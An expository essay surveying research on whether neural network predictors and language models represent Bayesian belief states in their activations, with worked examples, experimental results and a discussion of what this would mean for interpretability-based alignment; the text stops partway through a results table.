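# What Bayesian belief states in trained predictors would mean for AI alignment

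## What does it mean for a predictor to hold a Bayesian belief state?

A belief state is a probability distribution over something an observer cannot see, revised as new evidence arrives. Developers first train language models to predict text by assigning probabilities to the next piece of it. One conjecture is that models that predict well carry belief states, or close approximations to them, in their internal activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. The conjecture interests people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because present systems are hard to inspect. What a model writes may be mistaken or misleading. If its activations also held an orderly set of probabilities for the facts behind the text, a person could check those as well.

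"Belief" is a technical word here. It implies nothing about consciousness or conviction, and a pocket calculator running the right formula would qualify.

### Prediction and log loss

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers score it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. In base two, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and almost zero if it was close to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over an enormous body of text.

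Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise this score. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the unpredictability of the data sets a minimum for the average loss, and that a model reaches this minimum only if its probabilities equal the true ones for each context. If a word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, the model does best by giving that word a probability of 70%.

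Developers call this stage pretraining. Afterwards they usually train the model further by reward: the model produces whole answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that score well. This later stage is a growing source of improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report. The arguments about log loss apply to pretraining, so we can't conclude from them that a belief state survives the later training.

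### Hidden causes and the update rule

A latent variable is a fact or cause that influences the observed data but doesn't appear in it. For a text, latent variables often include who wrote it, for whom, and in what mood. *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, by Ray, Riechers and Shai, uses nearly the simplest possible example. Someone secretly picks one of two biased coins and flips it repeatedly. The latent variable is which coin they picked, and an observer who sees only the flips has to predict the next one.

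Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time, coin B 40%, and the flipper was equally likely to pick either. To apply Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis (the likelihood), then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. After one head, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for coin A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for coin B, so the posterior is two-thirds for A and one-third for B. A second head raises the probability of coin A to 80%. The best forecast for the third flip weights each coin's chance of heads by its posterior probability, giving 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or a 72% chance of heads. In text, the coins correspond to sources, which are the processes, authors or characters that could have produced the passage.

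Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that a model with the lowest possible average log loss over a family of such tasks must output exactly this mixture, with each hypothesis's prediction weighted by its posterior. The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data and capacity. It does not establish whether any given network can learn the ideal function, and it concerns only outputs.

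The flipper never swaps coins midway, but the hidden causes of a text do change as it goes along: a new speaker takes over, a story reaches its ending. A hidden Markov model describes causes that move. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and passes to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the state it is in. The observer sees the tokens and never the states. This is less restrictive than it sounds. Any data made of token sequences can count as the output of some hidden Markov model if one allows infinitely many states, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point out. (By the same token, calling language a hidden Markov model says very little about language.)

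Shai and colleagues write the observer's belief as η, a row of probabilities with one entry for each hidden state. For each token x there is a table T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. On seeing x, the observer replaces η with

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

The numerator is a matrix product. Its entry for each state j adds up, over all the states the process might have been in, the probability of having been there times the probability of emitting x and moving to j. The 1 at the end of the denominator is a column of ones, so ηT(x)1 is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one. That sum is also the probability the observer gave to x before x arrived, which is what log loss scores. The rule is Bayes' rule with the old belief as the prior, plus a step that accounts for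 the process moving to its next state.

The belief state is the posterior over the hidden state given the tokens so far. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which proposes a training method meant to produce such states, defines the term more abstractly, as any summary of the past that is as useful as the whole past for predicting the whole future. The posterior over hidden states meets that definition.

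### A process small enough to work by hand

Shai and colleagues introduce the idea with what they call the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit R, and repeats: …01R01R…. It has three hidden states, S0, S1 and SR, named for what the process is about to emit. With the states in that order, the tables have these rows:

- T(0): (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (1/2, 0, 0)
- T(1): (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1/2, 0, 0)

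The top row of T(0) means that the process always emits a 0 from S0 and moves to S1. The middle row is all zeros because S1 never emits a 0. The bottom row means that the process emits a 0 from SR half the time and then returns to S0.

An observer who starts watching at an arbitrary moment has the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 1, then ηT(1) = (1/6, 0, 1/3), the entries sum to 1/2, and the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). The 1 came either from S1, which always emits 1, or from SR, which emits 1 half the time, so S1 was twice as likely to be the source. Since S1 leads to SR, SR now has probability 2/3. If the next token is 0, the numerator is (1/3, 1/3, 0), its sum is 2/3, and the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0). The observer has ruled out SR and considers the other two states equally likely.

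If the tokens had come in the other order, 0 and then 1, the belief would have been (1/3, 2/3, 0) after the 0 and (0, 0, 1) after the 1, which is certainty that the random bit is next.

| Tokens so far | Belief over S0, S1, SR | Chance the next token is 0 | Chance the token after that is 0 | Chance of a second 0 if the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
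| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The next-token forecast is 50/50 in every row, but the forecasts for later tokens differ. A predictor that kept only its next-token forecast could not tell the rows apart, so after a 0 it would have to give the same answer in all of them, when the right answers are one-third, zero and one. Riechers and colleagues make the general point that a next-token distribution is not enough memory for continued prediction, because merging two situations that share only that distribution makes some later predictions less accurate. Someone who sees only the model's current forecast therefore cannot recover its belief state, which contains more information.

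Users of language models know that predictions improve with context. In this example they improve because the observer becomes less uncertain about the hidden state, and this carries over to larger cases. Three hidden states generate the data, but an observer can pass through seven distinct beliefs, four uncertain and three certain. The observer becomes certain of the state within three tokens. The lowest achievable average loss falls from 1 bit on the first token to 0.92 on the second, 0.67 on the third and 0.33 from the fourth onward, when the only unpredictable token is the random bit that occurs one time in three.

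Whether a real network has to store all this depends on its design. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a single internal state forward, so any distinction missing from that state is lost. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can access every earlier token in its context, so it could in principle recompute each answer from them. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

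### Looking inside

A transformer is a stack of layers, and at each token position every layer reads from and adds to a long vector called the residual stream. Researchers usually look for beliefs there with a probe, a small model, usually linear, that they train to read a given quantity from a network's activations. For the Zero-One-Random process, they would run a trained transformer on many strings, record the residual stream at each position, compute the correct belief with the update rule, and fit a linear map from the recorded vectors to the correct beliefs. If the map also predicts the correct beliefs on new strings, the belief is linearly decodable. Shai and colleagues did this with processes whose beliefs form far more intricate patterns, including a fractal.

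According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier probing work has shown that the residual stream holds information beyond the next-token prediction, but probing measures only whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, notes that a vector may still contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

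### Four claims under one name

Calling a predictor "Bayesian inside" could mean any of four things. Distinguishing them matters because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The weakest claim, the *output claim*, is that the network's predictions match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Agarwal and colleagues proved that perfect training would achieve this. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how actual language models revise their beliefs as evidence accumulates in the prompt, and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule. So even the output claim may not hold for a deployed system.

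The *encoding claim* adds that the activations contain the posterior in a readable form. Readability matters because the posterior is a function of the tokens, so a network that merely copied its input would contain the posterior for any decoder powerful enough to do the inference itself. Researchers usually rule out this trivial case by requiring that a linear probe recover the posterior. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information can be present without being linearly decodable, so a linear probe's failure does not prove absence. A network can also predict correctly without encoding the posterior linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights a researcher chose by hand, that predicts one of their test processes perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. They therefore count the linear encoding in their trained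 networks as an empirical finding that the theory did not require.

The *computation claim* is stronger still: the network makes its predictions by forming this posterior through something like Bayes' rule and then using it. I say "something like" because Bayes' rule updates each belief from the last, one token at a time, while attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions, handles those positions in parallel. Simplex, the research organisation behind much of the belief-state work, has derived a constrained form of updating that attention can carry out by adding up separate contributions from earlier positions. Its results differ, often considerably, from those of full Bayesian updating, but in Simplex's experiments the layers that follow bring the activations closer to the full Bayesian results.

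Probes alone cannot establish the computation claim. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports on a transformer trained on an arithmetic task, where linear probes recovered the intermediate quantities of a textbook method almost perfectly. This made the method only a plausible account of what the network does, especially since some of those quantities were already substantially decodable before training. Shai and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, writing that they "did not directly test" whether the representations they found implement Bayesian updating.

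Researchers have had this argument about the human mind for years. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the temptation to conclude from behaviour that fits Bayes' rule that something resembling the rule runs inside people's heads. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* criticises theories on which the brain acts only "as if" it were Bayesian, and calls that phrase "an abdication" of explanation. This criticism seems too harsh for neural networks, where a correct account of the outputs is useful in itself, but it is fair when someone presents such an account as a description of the mechanism.

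An experiment on flight recommendations shows that one of these claims can be true of a model while another is false. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and sees, after every round, which one the user preferred. The latent variable is how the user weighs departure time, duration, stops and price. The paper compares two versions of the same language model, Gemma-2 9B, one further trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian calculator and the other on the user's true choices. On test cases, the Bayes-trained version agreed with the calculator 84% of the time and the choice-trained version 69%, where guessing would give a third. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from both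 versions, though less faithfully from the choice-trained one. On these two measures, the versions differ only in degree.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then intervened by blending a pattern that represented a different preference into the residual stream, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied that it should. The Bayes-trained model responded correctly 77% of the time, on a measure that gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The choice-trained model scored 52%, close to chance. A probe could read a belief in that model, but the model's recommendations hardly drew on it. A second result points the same way. When the researchers calculated recommendations from the decoded beliefs, they beat the choice-trained model's own performance by nine percentage points and the Bayes-trained model's by only two.

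Even the Bayes-trained model is only partial evidence for the computation claim. Its belief could still be decoded from upper layers where overwriting it no longer had any effect. When the experimenters restricted attention so that information could flow only as step-by-step updating requires, the model's agreement with the calculator fell from 84% to 56%. When they allowed only the pattern that gathers all the evidence at once, agreement fell to 68%. The model's procedure looks closer to gathering the evidence at once, but it matches neither pattern. Both versions of the model also had extra training on this one task, so they are imperfect stand-ins for a model pretrained on general text.

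The last claim, the *human-variables claim*, is that the latent variables are ones people care about, such as whether a statement is true or whether a piece of code is safe to run. It is independent of the other three. A network could pass every test above while its beliefs concerned variables that no person would recognise, because pretraining favours a variable only so far as it helps to predict tokens. Experiments tend to hide this issue because the experimenter picks the variable in advance and knows what to probe for.

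*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes close to showing an unrecognisable belief. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary-looking text while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions at a time, switching between them according to a hidden Markov model. He chose directions that were unrelated to each other and hard to spot by eye. A small transformer trained on the text learned to track which direction was active. A linear read-out identified the right one 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The fit is far from exact, but the transformer had learned a belief about something that has no name and that a reader of the text would have no reason to suspect.

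Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. For example, the Zero-One-Random process can also be generated by a model with four hidden states, which flips the coin for the random bit one step early and stores the result. Both models produce the same strings with the same probabilities, but only the four-state model determines the random bit before emitting it. The data therefore can't be used to tell which set of hidden states is the real one. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn a minimal description, which may or may not be the one a person would choose. Simplex also reports that, for some processes, networks represent states that are not ordinary probabilities over hidden states when doing so describes the data more compactly.

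Sometimes the latent variable is only a way of describing the predictions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) restates a result from Bayesian statistics that if the probability a predictor gives to a series of observations does not depend on their order, then some latent variable has a prior and likelihood that reproduce its predictions, even if nobody built one in. We can therefore speak of the predictor's implicit beliefs, but the variable may not correspond to anything a person would want to ask about.

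### Four hopes for alignment

Finding a model's beliefs with probes requires the encoding claim to be true and, for questions people would actually ask, the human-variables claim too. Detecting when a model's outputs disagree with its beliefs requires the computation claim as well, because a belief that plays no part in producing an answer is poor evidence that the answer was insincere. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer, requires the encoding claim and depends most heavily on the human-variables claim. Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends mainly on the computation claim, because many procedures could match a Bayesian's outputs on familiar text but differ from them elsewhere.

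## Do trained networks hold belief states inside?

Small networks trained on artificial data largely do hold belief states. Researchers have repeatedly recovered close approximations of the correct belief state from these networks' activations. Only a few experiments have tested language models, and these had weaker results or narrower questions.

### The argument from low loss

The theoretical reason to expect belief states is that, to forecast every token correctly, a predictor must distinguish any two pasts that imply different probabilities for the rest of the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it, so two such pasts must imply different next-token probabilities after some continuation. A predictor that no longer distinguishes the pasts by then will give the same forecast for both and be wrong for at least one.

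In the Zero-One-Random process, "1, 0" and "0, 1" are such a pair. If a predictor merged them and the next token was 0, it could do no better than 50/50 on the token after that. An ideal observer would be certain of that token, so merging the two histories would add one bit of loss there.

A recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must keep in its internal state everything about the past that helps predict any part of the future. Shai and colleagues take this theorem from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. The theorem covers what information the network keeps but not how the network stores it, so the belief state could be in a form that no linear probe can read.

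The theorem does not apply to transformers because they can look at earlier tokens again and recompute a distinction that their final vector leaves out. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some data, a model can predict every next token perfectly even though the vector from which it computes its output is not a belief state. The same can happen when a model is trained to predict several future tokens at once. The proof does not cover the earlier layers. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the full belief is present somewhere across the layers at each position, but nobody has proved this.

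The theorem also applies only at the lowest possible loss, which real networks don't reach. The rarer two pasts are, the less merging them raises the average loss. If a pair turns up in one document in a million and merging them adds one bit of loss each time, the average loss rises by a millionth of a bit per document, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to separate them.

Sometimes training fails on most cases, not just rare ones. Hu and colleagues used a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one starting point. The network sees a list of all the connections, the start and a goal, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step is hard, because after that there is just one way to go. Transformers trained on next-token prediction learned to choose the first step at random and follow that path correctly, so with five paths they succeeded at most one time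 in five. A transformer can represent the solution, but training didn't produce it. Hu and colleagues' modified transformer, which also learns to predict backwards from the end of a text, solved every version of the puzzle. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* likewise adds a training objective to obtain belief states, which would be unnecessary if next-token prediction guaranteed them.

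### A fractal in the residual stream

Most work on whether ordinary training produces belief states stems from the 2024 experiments by Shai and colleagues. Their main test used a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in the same state with probability 90% and moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then emits the most likely token for the state it is now in with probability 85%, and each of the other two tokens with probability 7.5%.

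An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should give A's state a probability of 85%. A second A raises this to 97%. If the second token is B instead, the belief becomes 36% for A's state, 59% for B's and 5% for C's. In the Zero-One-Random process the observer soon became certain of the state, but here the observer never does, and new sequences keep leading to new beliefs.

Since the three probabilities sum to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token moves the point according to one of three rules, and applying these rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A network is unlikely to produce such an intricate pattern by accident.

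Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3. The transformer's residual stream had 64 numbers at each position. They used all possible input sequences to fit a linear regression from the final layer's activations to the correct beliefs. This gave a plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations formed the fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs can find patterns that aren't really there, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%, the fractal still appeared, with about the same error. When they assigned the fractal's points to the wrong sequences, the regression placed every activation at the centre of the triangle. They also repeated the analysis at checkpoints during training and found that the fractal emerged gradually, with the fit improving as the loss fell.

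The weakness of Mess3 is that any two different beliefs imply different next-token forecasts, so a network that stored only its forecast could look much the same as one that stored the whole belief.

### When the forecast does not reveal the belief

To separate beliefs from next-token forecasts, Shai and colleagues used the Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR), which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token forecast.

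For every pair of beliefs, they measured the distance between the network's representations of them. They compared this with the distance between the correct beliefs and with the distance between the correct next-token forecasts, using R², the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for. The belief distances gave an R² of 0.95 and the forecast distances 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token, as the argument from low loss suggests it should.

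However, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. This fits the theory, since the final layer needs only the forecast and can discard the rest. But a longer vector also gives the regression more numbers to use, so this test is easier to pass than the one for Mess3.

RRXOR is also the process that the hand-built transformer solves without a linear code, so other networks may not have this linear pattern.

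### From representation to computation

Two later papers used Mess3 to study whether the network uses these representations and how it updates them, which Shai and colleagues had not tested.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened on the original trained network. If its output depends on the belief, shifting the activations towards a different belief should change the next-token forecast to match. When they used ordinary regression to choose the direction of the shift, the forecast barely changed. The regression's plane was at 89.8 degrees to the one they found by searching directly for activations that control the output.

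The reason is that ordinary regression can put heavy weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary, as long as those small variations correlate with the belief. The network may ignore these variations completely. Emneby and colleagues discouraged such weighting with ridge regression, a standard technique that penalizes large weights. The resulting probe read the beliefs less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.004 instead of 0.0001, but it was better at finding what the network uses. When they used it to shift the activations, the mean squared error between the actual and intended forecasts fell from 0.21 to 0.002, about as low as the direct search achieved.

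This is good evidence that the output depends on a plane that closely resembles the triangle of beliefs. It is weaker evidence about belief updating, because the experimenters intervened just before the output, when the network only had its forecast left to compute, and because a belief and a forecast contain the same information in Mess3.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how the belief state forms. They trained single-layer transformers, in which an attention step is followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. After the attention step, the residual stream contained a fractal that differed from the one Bayes' rule produces. The Bayesian fractal appeared only after the MLP.

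Attention can add up contributions from earlier tokens, but each contribution depends only on its own token and how far back it was. The best an observer could do under a similar restriction is roughly

r = π + Σₙ (b(zₙ)Tⁿ − π)

Here π is the belief before seeing anything, zₙ is the token n places back, and b(zₙ) is the belief that this token alone would justify when it appeared. T is the table of probabilities for moving between hidden states, so multiplying by it n times accounts for the moves the process may have made since. The formula adds up the changes in belief that each token would cause on its own.

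The formula agrees with Bayes' rule after one token but diverges from it after more. In one version of Mess3 in the paper, each state persists 70% of the time and emits its most likely token 60% of the time. After one A, both methods assign a 60% probability to the state most likely to emit A. As the run of A's gets longer, that probability levels off at 82% under Bayes' rule and 93% under the formula, because the formula keeps adding the full effect of each A even though later A's provide less new information. In the trained networks, the MLP corrected most of this error.

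The theory predicted that the attention weights should make a token's influence depend on its distance, whatever the token was. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, that influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with every step back. The trained networks closely followed this rule. When x is above one-third, the factor is negative, so the influence of past tokens should alternate in sign. An attention head, the unit that computes these weights, cannot make them negative. Networks with one head predicted worse in these cases, and adding a second head, which supplied the negative contributions, fixed the problem.

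This is the strongest evidence so far for the computation claim, because the researchers derived details of the mechanism from the theory and then found them in the weights. But it covers only half of the mechanism, since the paper describes the MLP's correction as a smooth warping of the fractal without explaining how it works. The formula for attention also fits less well when the tokens are very informative about the hidden state, and the experiments cover only single-layer networks on one family of processes.

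### Belief states that are not probabilities

In all these experiments the belief was a set of probabilities for hidden states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) tests processes that are poorly described this way, because no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate them. A short list of numbers is still enough to predict them exactly. The update rule is the same as for a hidden Markov model, but the entries of the belief vector η and of the tables T(x) can be negative. The vector η still determines the probability of every possible future, although its entries need not be probabilities themselves.

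One of these processes, the Bloch Walk, produces the kind of data that would come from repeatedly measuring a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. Its predictive states fill part of a disc. Another, the Moon process, produces data that no finite quantum system could, though three numbers are enough to track it. The experiment uses token sequences and networks on ordinary computers, so nothing about it is physically quantum.

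Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, then compared the angles between pairs of predictive states with the angles between the network's representations of them. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the compact descriptions. For a conventional alternative, beliefs from a hidden Markov model that approximates the process by remembering the last three tokens, R² was 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. The experiment shows that the networks readily learn something other than ordinary probabilities when that is more compact. It doesn't show that they avoid ordinary probabilities in general, because a finer approximation might have done better.

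This supports the argument from low loss, because the theory only requires a summary of the past that is good enough to predict the future. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to read off the probability of a particular fact, since a network could hold a perfect predictive state that doesn't represent that probability in any natural way.

### Comparisons with exact posteriors

Each network so far learned one process with fixed rules, which training could build into the weights. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra used a new problem in every sequence, so the network had to compute the posterior from its input.

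In one task the hidden variable is a one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. Each revealed pair rules out one output for the remaining inputs, and the correct forecast gives equal probability to every output that is left. There are more than two quintillion possible matchings, so a network cannot memorise them all. Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy of the network's forecast, a measure of its uncertainty in bits, with the entropy of the exact answer. For a transformer with 2.7 million parameters, the two differed by 0.003 bits on average.

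In another task, each sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the network received the model's probability tables at the start. On sequences no longer than those used in training, a transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits. On sequences two and a half times as long, the error rose to 0.029 bits, which is still small. Because two forecasts can be equally uncertain yet favour different tokens, the predicted distributions were also compared directly with the Bayesian ones, and they were almost identical.

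The paper then compares different network designs on the same task:

| Design | Average error in bits |
|---|---|
| Mamba, which carries a running state forward and controls its updates according to the input | 0.024 |
| Transformer | 0.049 |
| MLP, which receives the whole context at once | 0.40 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | 0.41 |

This transformer is almost the same size as the one with an error of 0.000075 bits, but its error is about 650 times larger. Agarwal and colleagues explain that they optimised the more accurate one for the task. Two transformers can differ this much, so Mamba's lead in the table is weak evidence that its architecture is better.

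The LSTM's failure seems to conflict with the results of Riechers and colleagues, whose LSTMs learned predictive states very accurately. The results probably differ because their networks handled a single process with fixed rules, whereas this LSTM had to read and apply new tables each time. A network may be able to track beliefs about a familiar process without having a general procedure for Bayesian inference.

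These numbers are harder to interpret because the paper describes the training target as the next symbol in one place and as the posterior over hidden states in another. If it was the posterior, the network was trained directly to output beliefs, and the result is weaker evidence about what next-token prediction produces by itself.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the activations in Mamba's last layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. A transformer without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.8 bits on the longest sequences. So a network can closely match the exact posterior at familiar lengths without having learned a procedure that works on longer ones.

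### Two experiments with language

None of these networks had learned a human language. The processes that Shai and colleagues used had at most five hidden states and three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. They point out that a full belief state for language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold it only in compressed form. (One possibility, which Simplex has since reported in synthetic data, is to keep a separate belief for each independent factor.)

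In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve and examined its forecast for the next number. The model had received no special training for the experiment. The latent variables are the curve's mean and spread (standard deviation). After about 100 numbers, the model's forecast closely matched the distribution that had generated them.

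They then varied the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the spread at 100, and recorded the activations, which lay along a smooth curve with neighbouring means next to each other. Varying the spread produced a second curve. Linear probes could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, but a probe trained on one part of the curve stopped working further along it.

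The curvature matters for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. This vector is usually the difference between two average activations, so steering moves along the straight line between them. Sarfati and colleagues used this method to move the forecast's mean from 300 to 500, halfway to 700. The mean moved as intended, but the spread grew far beyond 100, because the midpoint of a straight line between two points on a curve is not on the curve. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. Editing one belief along a straight line may therefore change another by accident.

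These curves show the model's estimates of the mean and the spread. A full posterior would also include the uncertainty in each estimate, which the experiment did not test for separately. After 100 numbers, little uncertainty about the mean remains, so an estimate is hard to distinguish from a posterior.

A second test examined how Llama updates its forecast. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the mean suddenly changed to 700. A Bayesian observer who assumes that the distribution never changes would average all the numbers, and after 100 new ones would still estimate the mean at about 336. Llama's forecast moved to the new mean much faster. The forecast's spread widened at the switch and took around 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model does not behave like this observer. But a Bayesian observer who expected occasional changes would also adapt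 quickly, and ordinary text is full of changes. In a longer test with repeated switches, the model adapted faster each time, as such an observer might. The results therefore rule out Bayesian updating that assumes a fixed distribution, but not Bayesian updating with other prior assumptions.

Jerpelea planted a known latent variable in text by steering the model that wrote it, Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. He used eight steering directions arranged on a ring, with one active at a time. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 95% and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, so each lasted about 20 tokens on average. He then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the resulting 400,000 short documents, which contained about 102 million tokens.

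His ideal observer knew the ring and could calculate how each direction affected Gemma's choice of words. The new model had only the text, in which each token carried about a tenth of a bit of evidence. A linear probe on the model's best layer predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. That is far below the values for Mess3 and RRXOR, but this variable only faintly influenced the text, which contained much else to predict.

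Two control models help to interpret the score. The first was trained on text without steering, and its activations matched the ideal beliefs poorly. The second was trained on text with the same eight directions, but the active direction could jump to any of the other seven instead of only to its neighbours. This control reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents, so most of the main model's score comes from recognising which direction is active now, and only the remaining 0.08 could come from having learned the ring. When Jerpelea looked only at text before the first switch, where the ring provides no information, the gap between this control and the main model disappeared. We would expect this if the main model had learned how the hidden variable moves and used this to make predictions.

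The way the model represents the eight states supports this. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, again using only text before the first switch, and checked how well the averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, whereas in both control models it ranked somewhere in the middle. But he did not intervene on the activations, so nobody knows whether the model's predictions depend on the representation the probe found.

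### What each result supports

The evidence for the four claims distinguished earlier varies widely. In the table, "partly" means the evidence is favourable but incomplete, and a dash means the experiment did not test the claim.

| Experiment | Output claim | Encoding claim | Computation claim | Human-variables claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues: Mess3 and RRXOR | Yes | Yes | – | – |
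| Emneby and colleagues: interventions on Mess3 | – | Yes | Partly: the output depends on the belief | – |
| Piotrowski and colleagues: single-layer networks | – | Yes | Partly: attention explained, MLP not | – |
| Riechers and colleagues: quantum and post-quantum processes | – | Yes, but not as probabilities | – | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues: new problem in each sequence | Yes | Partly | Partly | – |
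| Sarfati and colleagues: Llama and lists of numbers | Partly | Partly: estimates only | – | Yes, for mean and spread |
| Jerpelea: variable planted in text | – | Partly | – | – |

The last column is nearly empty because researchers can check a network's belief against the correct posterior only if they know the process that generated the data. So far, they have had to invent that process themselves. Nobody knows the process behind ordinary text, so researchers have no correct posterior to compare with for the questions people actually ask language models. They can still check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other and change sensibly with evidence.

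## Do the probabilities that language models state behave like a posterior?

The best current models state probabilities that come close to behaving like a posterior when they can reason before answering. Without reasoning, language models often state probabilities that contradict each other or respond poorly to evidence. Anyone who can question a model can check this, since most of the tests compare its answers with each other and none needs access to its activations. The results are harder to interpret as evidence about what happens inside the model.

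### The law of total probability

If X is an event and z stands for the possible values of a latent variable, the probabilities in a posterior must satisfy

P(X) = Σ P(z)P(X|z)

Here P(X|z) is the probability of X if z is the true value. The overall probability of X is the average of P(X|z) over all values of z, weighted by the probability of each value. Anyone whose probabilities break this law will get one answer by estimating the probability of X directly and a different one by averaging over z.

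In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on this law, which a safety proposal called Scientist AI would train a predictor to obey. One item concerns the claim that an invented textile plant will close. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Of the sources that report on them, 65% are careful and are right 85% of the time, while the rest are careless and are right 55% of the time. Two sources report that the plant will stay open and one reports that it will close. The model is given the sources' past records but has to infer which sources are careful.

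One of the sources predicting that the plant will stay open is the Vigoum Gazette. Given all the records, the probability that the Gazette is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of the five probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a model got every part right, so that the calculated answer was 30.7%, but said 35% when asked directly. The log-odds are −0.81 for 30.7% and −0.62 for 35%, so the gap would be about 0.2. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

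Other items concern faults in a machine, or claims with several parts that use invented names so that the model can't answer from memory. Some items give every number, while others use only words such as "usually". All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

A gap can mean that a model's judgments are inconsistent, or only that its answers vary with the wording of the question. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and used the variation between them to measure the rewording noise. Averaging each gap over three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that third from the mean square of the averaged gaps and took the square root. The result, called the persistent gap, is close to zero for a model whose answers vary with the wording but are consistent on average.

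| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Correlation between gap and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
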